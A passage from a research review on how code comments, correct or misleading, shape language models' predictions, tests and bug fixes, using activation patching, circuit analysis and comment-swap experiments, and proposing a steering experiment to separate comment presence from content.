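Changing the code instead of the cue lowered correct predictions by 40.0 to 46.7 percentage points and passing assertions by 30.3 to 43.9 points. Correct predictions fell by an average of 39.7 points across both kinds of conflict. All 16 comparisons remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

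Many of the errors match the misleading text. Depending on the model and the kind of conflict, up to 49 percent of all predictions matched that text instead of the code. In the tests, 18 to 42 percent of assertions followed the misleading text, while 9 to 23 percent were wrong in some other way. Up to 15 percent passed only because they didn't expose the conflict. For example, if a comment describes addition but the code multiplies, `assert compute(2, 2) == 4` passes under either reading, so the developer gets no sign that anything is wrong.

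The snippets with a changed cue are better evidence about comments because their code is identical to the aligned version. When the code changes instead, a model might be wrong because the more common version of that code appears often in its training data. For example, it could treat `n % 2 == 1` as `n % 2 == 0` even without a comment.

The way the researchers selected the snippets also explains much of the size of the drops. They kept a pair only if at least one of the four models predicted the aligned output correctly and then followed the cue on the conflicting version. With 45 pairs and four models, this guarantees that at least 45 of the 180 predictions for each kind of conflict went from right to wrong, a drop of 25 percentage points before counting any that went from wrong to right. The significance tests don't account for this selection. The study shows that misleading text can change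 a model's answer, but its error rates are not estimates of how often outdated comments mislead models in ordinary code.

### From the changed words to the answer

For output prediction, the researchers used 45 pairs for each of two kinds of conflict. They patched each pair in two directions in each of four models, for a total of 720 runs. In each run they tried every layer and every position from the first changed token onwards. The table gives the median layer at which recovery was highest (layers are numbered from zero) and the median of the highest recovery.

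| Position | Output prediction | Test generation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed words | layer 2, recovery 1.01 | layer 2, recovery 1.01 |
| Intermediate tokens in the prompt | layers 10–11, recovery 0.52 | layers 8–10, recovery 0.54 |
| Tokens in the model's own assertion | not applicable | layers 11–13, recovery 0.54 |
| Last position before the answer | layers 23–26, recovery 1.00 | last layer, recovery 1.00 |

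In one published example, a comment or name contains the word "odd" while the code tests for an even number. Patching Qwen2.5 has a strong effect at the word "odd" in the early layers, then at the token `0` in the code in later layers, and at the final token of the prompt in the last layers. The `0` is the same in the "even" and "odd" versions of the program, but its hidden state differs because the model has already processed one word or the other. Swapping that hidden state shifts the answer, which is evidence that the model uses the information.

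The high recovery in the early layers and the last layer is largely a result of the method. Patching the changed words in an early layer is almost the same as editing the program, so recovery should be close to 1. At the end of the last layer, the next token depends only on the hidden state at the last position, so copying that state has to reproduce the source program's preference. The peak "around layer 2" may be little more than a small fluctuation among several early layers that all score close to 1.

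The intermediate tokens are more informative, because nothing in the method determines which ones will matter. Abdelsalam and colleagues call them carrier tokens and count only those with a recovery of at least 0.3. They found 2,640 in the 720 runs, with a median of one per run and a mean of 3.67, so a minority of runs have many. In most runs, few of the tokens between the changed words and the answer had a large effect on their own. Others might matter only in combination, which patching one position at a time would miss.

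Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch can raise a recovery score like this one merely by damaging the model, because damage makes it less certain of the wrong answer. If the two margins are 3 and −3, a patch that makes the two answers equally likely brings the margin to 0 and scores 0.5, close to the median for carrier tokens. Hidden states from a nearly identical program are unlikely to do that much damage, but the researchers could check by reporting the two answers' logits separately or by patching in hidden states from an unrelated snippet.

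The movement from early words to the last position also occurs outside code. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) found the same shift when models completed sentences about, for instance, a linguist who sees a student. In *What's in a Name?*, the effect of patching the medical model Meditron3 peaked at 0.18 in layer 4 at the end of the drug's name, and at 0.27 in layer 25 at the end of the prompt. At the first token after the name, the effect peaked in layer 14 at only about 0.01.

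Any left-to-right model has to bring the relevant information to the last position before it can answer. The code study adds that a misleading word can take effect partly through particular code tokens along the way. In a related case, *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) traced a number through a chain of variable assignments. The positions that mattered were the right-hand sides of the relevant assignments and two tokens in the final question. The structure of those programs explains why these tokens matter. Abdelsalam and colleagues' example suggests something similar, since the `0` is part of the condition that the misleading word describes. However, one example can't establish that carrier tokens usually have this role.

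### The extra stage in test generation

In a test, the model writes several tokens of its own before it reaches the expected value. To study these tokens, the researchers put each generated assertion back into the prompt up to the equals signs, as in `assert compute(4) ==`, and patched the model as it predicted the next token. They left out assertions where the cue and the code lead to the same value.

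The misleading information then appeared at some tokens of the half-written assertion, in slightly later layers than at the carrier tokens in the original code. On average, 1.64 tokens in the assertion and 2.35 in the prompt passed the 0.3 threshold, which are similar shares of the available positions (4.6 and 5.3 percent). The effect of a wrong comment is therefore present in both the code and the model's own text by the time the model chooses the expected value.

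This might make the error harder to undo during generation. A tool that removed the comment's influence only at the comment's own tokens in a late layer could leave the copies at the code and in the assertion. Abdelsalam and colleagues didn't test such a correction, but they suggest that developers could eventually monitor such signals and run extra checks when a model relies on misleading text.

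### How a small model completes a docstring

These experiments show where information is, but not how the model processes it. Because the researchers replaced whole hidden states, they can't tell which attention heads carried the information or how the model weighed the comment against the code. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes an earlier study that went further, in which Heimersheim and Janiak found a circuit, or set of components that work together, for completing Python docstrings. They studied a much smaller model, with four layers of attention heads and no MLPs (the small networks that process each position separately).

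```python
def move(self, speed, angle, colour, delay):
    """Move the marker.

    :param speed: how fast it moves
    :param angle: where it points
    :param
```

The next word should be `colour`, the argument that follows `angle` in the function's first line. The model finds it roughly as follows:

1. In the second layer, a head at the last `param` attends to the word after the previous `param`, which is `angle`, and copies information about it to the last position.
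2. In the same layer, information about `angle` in the function's first line moves to the comma after it. In the third layer, another head moves it on to `colour`, whose hidden state now indicates that `angle` came before it.
3. In the fourth layer, two heads at the last position use this match to attend most strongly to `colour`, and copy that name to the output.

The comma after `angle` works much like a carrier token in the larger models. The model stores information there before moving it to another position, even though the comma itself doesn't indicate the answer. Here the researchers also know which heads write the information and which ones read it.

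The prompts used to test the circuit included extra argument names, which prevented the model from finding the answer by counting lines. The full model chose the right name 56 percent of the time. With only eight heads left intact, it did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for guessing. Keeping three more heads raised its accuracy to 58 percent, so the original eight don't account for everything the model does.

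*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* later used an automatic search to find a circuit with 79 percent fewer connections than the eight-head version and better scores on all the original measures. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the circuit's score varies greatly between prompts and depends on how researchers disable the rest of the model. Low scores in some of these tests suggest that important computation also happens at positions outside the proposed circuit. Fully explaining how a 32-layer model handles a misleading comment would be much harder.

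### Wording and presence

The patching study and *Inside Out* examine different properties of comments. In the example about even and odd numbers, both versions have a comment, so a probe for the presence of comments should give nearly the same reading for both. Patching between them can reveal the effect of the word "odd", but not the effect of having a comment at all. The direction that Imani and colleagues used is the same for every program at a given layer, so it can't represent what a particular comment says.

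This difference could help explain why deactivating the comment concept had mostly small effects on translation and completion. The larger models in *Inside Out* may also store a comment's meaning at code tokens, which a shift at the last token would leave unchanged.

Researchers could study presence with patching too, but they couldn't simply delete the comment, because its tokens would then have no counterpart in the other program. They could instead move its text into an unused string, as in the replacement tests for probes, and adjust the string to the same number of tokens. A normal patch would copy the whole hidden state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats many kinds of patching as replacing only part of a hidden state, along chosen directions. With the CAV $v$ as the only direction, the patch would be

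$$h' = h_{\text{destination}} + \big(v^\top h_{\text{source}} - v^\top h_{\text{destination}}\big)\, v .$$

This changes the comment reading by exactly the difference between the two programs, so researchers wouldn't need to choose a target such as 0.99. Suppose the whole hidden state gives a recovery of 0.9 at some layer. If the part along $v$ gave 0.8, the comment direction would account for most of the effect at that position. If it gave 0.05, the probe would have found a direction that separates the two programs but has little influence on the answer.

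## Whether a comment's content matters more than its presence

A direction that represents only the presence of comments can't explain why a model would answer differently when two comments have similar length and style but different content. Researchers have compared such comments by editing their text and found large differences in the models' answers.

### Comments from a stronger model

*Talking to Itself While Coding* has the most detailed comparison. Three stronger models, Grok-4.1-Fast, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Claude Opus 4.7, solved problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of 1,055 competitive programming problems. Each wrote 5 to 15 lines of comments about its approach, followed by the program. The researchers put only the comments at the start of a weaker model's answer, as if the weaker model had written them, and let it continue from there.

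The table shows the average change in pass@1, the share of problems that a model's first program solves. It covers all 12 pairings of the three stronger models with four weaker ones (Qwen3-8B, Seed-Coder-8B, CodeGeeX4-9B and Gemma-4-E4B).

| Comments at the start of the answer | Change in pass@1 (points) |
|---|---|
| From a solution that passed its tests | +17.2 |
| The same comments with their lines shuffled | +11.7 |
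| From a solution that failed | +0.1 |
| For a different problem | −20.8 |
| Random text of the same length | −17.9 |

In the baseline for these changes, the weaker models wrote their own comments. They received the same instruction to begin with a comment block, and comments made up about half or more of the code they wrote on their own. The 17.2 points are therefore the advantage of a stronger model's correct comments over the weaker model's own. This makes the experiment a good test of content, but it provides little evidence about the effect of having comments at all.

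One problem asks how many words a person could have meant to type if they may have held down one key too long. For `abbcccc`, the answer is 5, counting the word as typed, one version with fewer b's and three with fewer c's. On its own, Qwen3-8B multiplied the lengths of the runs of equal letters, which gives 1 × 2 × 4 = 8. Gemini's comments described adding up the extra letters instead, and with them Qwen3-8B wrote a correct program.

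The researchers warn against treating the result for failed solutions as a clean comparison between right and wrong comments. Problems that a strong model fails are usually far too hard for a weak one. Qwen3-8B by itself solved only 2.7 percent of the problems that Gemini failed, so wrong comments could hardly lower its score. Comments on such problems may also sound more hesitant.

To avoid this, the researchers took Gemini's correct comments and had a language model change one central step in each block. The edits kept the length, number of lines and confident tone. On average, they altered 2.3 of about 10 lines.

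| Model | Own comments | Correct comments | One step corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6% | 70.8% | 48.2% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 43.9% | 58.3% | 41.9% |
| CodeGeeX4-9B | 26.4% | 52.3% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 71.3% | 85.2% | 74.2% |

Scores averaged 18.5 points lower with corrupted comments than with correct ones on the same problems. A presence direction can't explain this gap, because both versions contain the same amount of commenting in the same style.

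Shuffling the comment lines preserved 68 percent of the gain, so the models don't need to follow them in order as a derivation. The researchers describe the lines as local hints that work largely independently. Some hints matter more than others, since in the corruption test one wrong central step removed the whole benefit while most of the other lines were still correct.

Comments for a different problem did more harm than random text, which suggests that the models tried to follow them. Of 10,076 paired attempts, 946 succeeded only with the random text and 650 only with the comments for another problem. Both did the most harm on easy problems, which the weaker models could often solve without help.

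The researchers repeated the main comparison on 130 Java tasks and 61 C# tasks that require writing a whole class inside a real software project, this time with comments written by Claude Opus 4.7. Across the four weaker models, correct comments in Java turned 41 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Comments for another task turned 18 failures into successes and 65 successes into failures in Java, and 4 and 16 respectively in C#. Where Claude's own solution had passed, correct comments beat irrelevant ones by 75 cases to 9 in Java and 20 to 2 in C#. The Java result makes it less likely that the effect of comment content is limited to short Python puzzles.

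### More comments without better information

Across 88 models on LiveCodeBench, the amount of commenting is unrelated to pass@1. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B solved 81.0 percent of the problems with 0.1 percent of its output in comments, and an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 81.5 percent with 71.4 percent in comments. If comments improved a model's work regardless of their content, we might expect models that comment more to solve more problems.

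This comparison can't rule out an effect, because the models differ in many other ways. Some also work out their solutions before writing any code and have less need for comments. DeepSeek-R1-0528, for example, reasons at length first and solved 84.4 percent of the problems with almost no comments. Within each model, the share of comments was also usually only weakly correlated with success on a problem, with a median rank correlation of −0.05. The strongest correlation had an absolute value of 0.53, so a few models may be exceptions.

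Changing the instruction is a better test because it compares each model with itself. The researchers gave 14 models nine commenting instructions. The table compares results for two of those instructions with results for no instruction, using simple averages over the models.

| Instruction about comments | Share of code in comments | Average pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Write none | 6.3% | 51.6% |
| No instruction | 22.7% | 54.8% |
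| Write detailed comments | 55.4% | 54.4% |

Asking a model for more comments doesn't reliably lead it to a better solution. More than doubling the share of comments left the average score almost unchanged, although detailed comments raised Qwen3-8B's score from 37.0 to 41.3 percent and lowered GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's from 64.6 to 56.5 percent. Qwen3-8B's gain was the only statistically significant one among the four weaker models, and it was about 24 percent as large as the model's gain from a stronger model's correct comments.

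Asking for a plan didn't help much either. In one version, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and GPT-OSS-120B wrote a structured plan in comments before the code. In another, they wrote a separate plan and then received it along with the problem. Across both models and both versions, pass@1 changed by −0.6 to +1.9 points, and none of the four changes was significant.

Forbidding comments did hurt some models. The largest losses were 14.5 points for Gemma-4-E4B, 13.6 for GPT-5.4-Nano and 6.9 for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, all of which normally comment heavily. Two other heavy commenters, Qwen3-235B-A22B and MiMo-V2-Flash, had no significant losses, but comments made up about a quarter of their code despite the instruction. The losses fit either explanation, because a model that can't write comments neither sees documented code nor has a place to plan its solution.

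### Comments in code that a model reads

These comments are all in the model's own answer, whereas *Inside Out* studies comments in code that the model receives. A comment at the start of an answer describes a program that hasn't been written yet, so it can supply the entire idea for the program, while a comment in existing code may only repeat information that is already in the code. The 17-point gain is therefore weak evidence of how much comments help with a task such as translation.

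Comments in the input can still be essential when they state a requirement that the code omits, as in the nearby-devices bug. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such comments help models fix bugs.

For their main experiment, the researchers collected 116,372 Java methods from public bug fixes, each in a faulty and a corrected version. Fewer than a fifth of the methods had comments, and many of those comments were poor, so the researchers removed all of them. GPT-3.5 then wrote five one-sentence comments for each method, covering what it does, why it exists, how it works, how to use it and what properties it has. The researchers trained two small models to repair the faulty versions, each once with these comments and once without, and tested them on 11,637 other methods.

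The table shows the share of repairs identical to the programmer's.

| Model | Training | No comments in test | Comments based on corrected code | Comments based on faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | Without comments | 3.26% | 3.73% | 2.92% |
| CodeT5+ | With comments | 2.78% | 9.80% | 2.67% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | Without comments | 5.57% | 7.90% | same or slightly lower |
| DeepSeek-Coder | With comments | 5.09% | 12.77% | same or slightly lower |

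The comments in the last two columns are of the same kind but differ in content. For the CodeT5+ model trained with comments, comments based on the corrected code more than tripled the number of exact repairs, while comments based on the faulty code were no better than having none. If comments helped just by being present, both columns should have shown a benefit.

The size of the gain is less realistic than the contrast, because GPT-3.5 saw the corrected method and its comments could reveal the repair, especially in the sentence about how the method works. When Vitale and colleagues removed that sentence and retrained CodeT5+, it still produced exact repairs 91 percent more often than the model trained and tested without comments. But the other four sentences also came from the corrected code. The researchers wanted to simulate ideal documentation, and their results are an optimistic estimate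 of the gain from comments that programmers actually leave in faulty code.

Both trained models are tiny by current standards, with 220 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In a small additional test, GPT-4.1 improved from 6.11 to 8.63 percent with the comments based on corrected code, without special training. In one example, a comment's sentence about exceptions seems to have led a model to a wrong repair. The model repaired the method correctly after the researchers deleted that part of the comment.

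The older work that Imani and colleagues review also suggests that content matters more than presence, though less directly. Macke and Doyle (2024) found that wrong comments harm unit-test generation more than missing ones, which would be unexpected if models depended mainly on the presence of comments. Removing comments improved results on RepoQA, a 2024 benchmark for understanding long code, but this is harder to interpret because removal also shortens the text that a model has to search. Another study in the review found that comments had no significant effect on describing and deciphering obfuscated code.

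### Misleading text inside and outside comments

In *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025), misleading messages lowered models' accuracy about equally whether they appeared as comments or as print statements. The study removed all comments from short Python programs, then inserted the messages in one form or the other. The models had to predict what each program returns, which the messages don't affect. Averaged over 17 models that answered directly, misleading comments lowered accuracy by 13.5 percentage points and misleading print statements by 13.3.

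This test included the three base models from *Inside Out*. The table gives their losses in percentage points on programs from two benchmarks, CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench.

| Model | Comments, CRUXEval | Prints, CRUXEval | Comments, LiveCodeBench | Prints, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 15.5 | 11.1 | 20.7 | 17.2 |
| General | 10.8 | 14.2 | 19.5 | 14.1 |
| Reasoning | 3.1 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

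Both kinds of message lowered the reasoning model's accuracy much less than that of the other two models, which supports the idea that working through a program step by step reduces dependence on its comments. But accuracy alone understates the effect of a false comment. When the comment was a plausible wrong hint about the result, the reasoning model's accuracy fell by only about one point, while its average reasoning on the LiveCodeBench programs grew from 1,518 to 3,713 tokens. In 4 of 479 cases, its reasoning exceeded 32,000 tokens.

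Telling a model to ignore comments was of limited use. When DeepSeek-V3 answered directly, misleading comments lowered its accuracy on the LiveCodeBench programs from 67.8 to 39.7 percent, and an instruction to ignore them raised it only to 41.8 percent. With step-by-step reasoning, the instruction raised accuracy from 70.2 to 82.1 percent, still well below the 92.1 percent without misleading comments. This supports Imani and colleagues' decision not to rely on such instructions.

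*CodeCrash* tested models from 2024 and early 2025. As of December 2026, no comparable test of misleading comments seems to exist for the strongest current models, which are much better at programming and may be harder to mislead.

### How presence could still matter

The evidence that a comment's content matters is strong, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect from the comment's presence. Well-documented code in a model's training data may come disproportionately from careful programmers. A model that detects comments could then continue in the style of careful code, regardless of what the comments contain. An effect of two or three points would be easy to miss beside the much larger effects of correct and incorrect content.

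Some results suggest that comments can help even when they contain little information. *Talking to Itself While Coding* tested vague versions of Gemini's correct comments, with general descriptions in place of algorithm names and exact conditions. The change lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 7.0 points and Seed-Coder-8B's by 5.3. The original comments had raised those scores by 17.2 and 14.4 points, so the vague ones kept roughly 60 percent of the gain. Perhaps a confident, orderly description helps in itself. It is at least as likely that the vague comments still contained useful hints, because they could name the broad type of algorithm and made no false claims.

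A comment's presence could also change how much weight a model gives to its content. In *CodeCrash*, misleading comments hurt the reasoning models more than misleading print statements did in every comparison. Lam and colleagues suggest these models treat comments as authoritative guidance on what the code does. Even if a comment signal had no benefit of its own, it could make a correct comment more helpful and a wrong one more harmful. However, print statements differ from comments in other ways, since they are executable code and a model can recognise that they don't affect the returned value.

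Identifier matches dropped when Imani and colleagues deactivated the comment concept. This is also consistent with the presence of a comment having an effect, but it is weak evidence, because any shift of that size in the model's representation might have caused the drop.

### Crossing content with the comment signal

An experiment could separate these possibilities by combining correct, wrong and absent comments with the concept switched on and off. Bug fixing would be a suitable task, with programs like this one:

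```java
// Sort the names, ignoring case.
Collections.sort(names);
```

An experiment could give a model the same Java sorting code with a correct comment, a wrong comment or no comment. The code would use Java's default order, which puts "Zoe" before "adam". The correct comment would say to ignore case, which reveals a bug in the code, and the wrong comment would say "Sort the names, capitals first". The tests would require an order that ignores case in all three versions. Researchers should choose tasks that the model sometimes solves without a comment, so that adding one can raise or lower its score.

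Imani and colleagues' steering rule would need a small change, because activation would do nothing to commented programs whose readings are already past the target. A better rule would set the hidden state's component along the CAV to the average for commented code in every "on" run, and to the average for stripped code in every "off" run. All three versions would then have the same reading in each condition.

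Let $s_{c,\mathrm{on}}$ and $s_{c,\mathrm{off}}$ be the success rates for comment version $c$. The average effect of the concept, $P$, and its effect on the model's reliance on content, $G$, are

$$P = \frac{1}{3}\sum_c \left(s_{c,\mathrm{on}} - s_{c,\mathrm{off}}\right), \qquad G = (s_{\mathrm{correct,on}} - s_{\mathrm{wrong,on}}) - (s_{\mathrm{correct,off}} - s_{\mathrm{wrong,off}}) .$$

The invented success rates below, in percent, show what three kinds of effect would look like.

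| Effect of the concept | Correct, on / off | Wrong, on / off | Absent, on / off | P | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 / 70 | 40 / 40 | 55 / 55 | 0 | 0 |
| Helps whatever the comment says | 70 / 65 | 40 / 35 | 55 / 50 | 5 | 0 |
| Makes the model rely more on comments | 70 / 60 | 40 / 50 | 55 / 55 | 0 | 20 |

In the last row, the concept has a large effect that cancels out in the average, because it helps when comments are correct and hurts when they are wrong. *Inside Out* could not have detected this pattern, since it has no condition with deliberately wrong comments.

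Each steered run would also need control runs with random shifts of the same size. Another version, with the correct sentence in an unused string instead of a comment, would show whether the concept affects how the model uses comments in particular or any English in the code.

The experiment would need many more programs than the 43 in the translation test. If success rates are near 50 percent and the four results used to calculate $G$ are independent, the standard error of $G$ is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ programs, or 15 percentage points with 43 programs and 2.5 with 1,600. Using the same programs in every condition should reduce the error, because much of the variation in difficulty would cancel.
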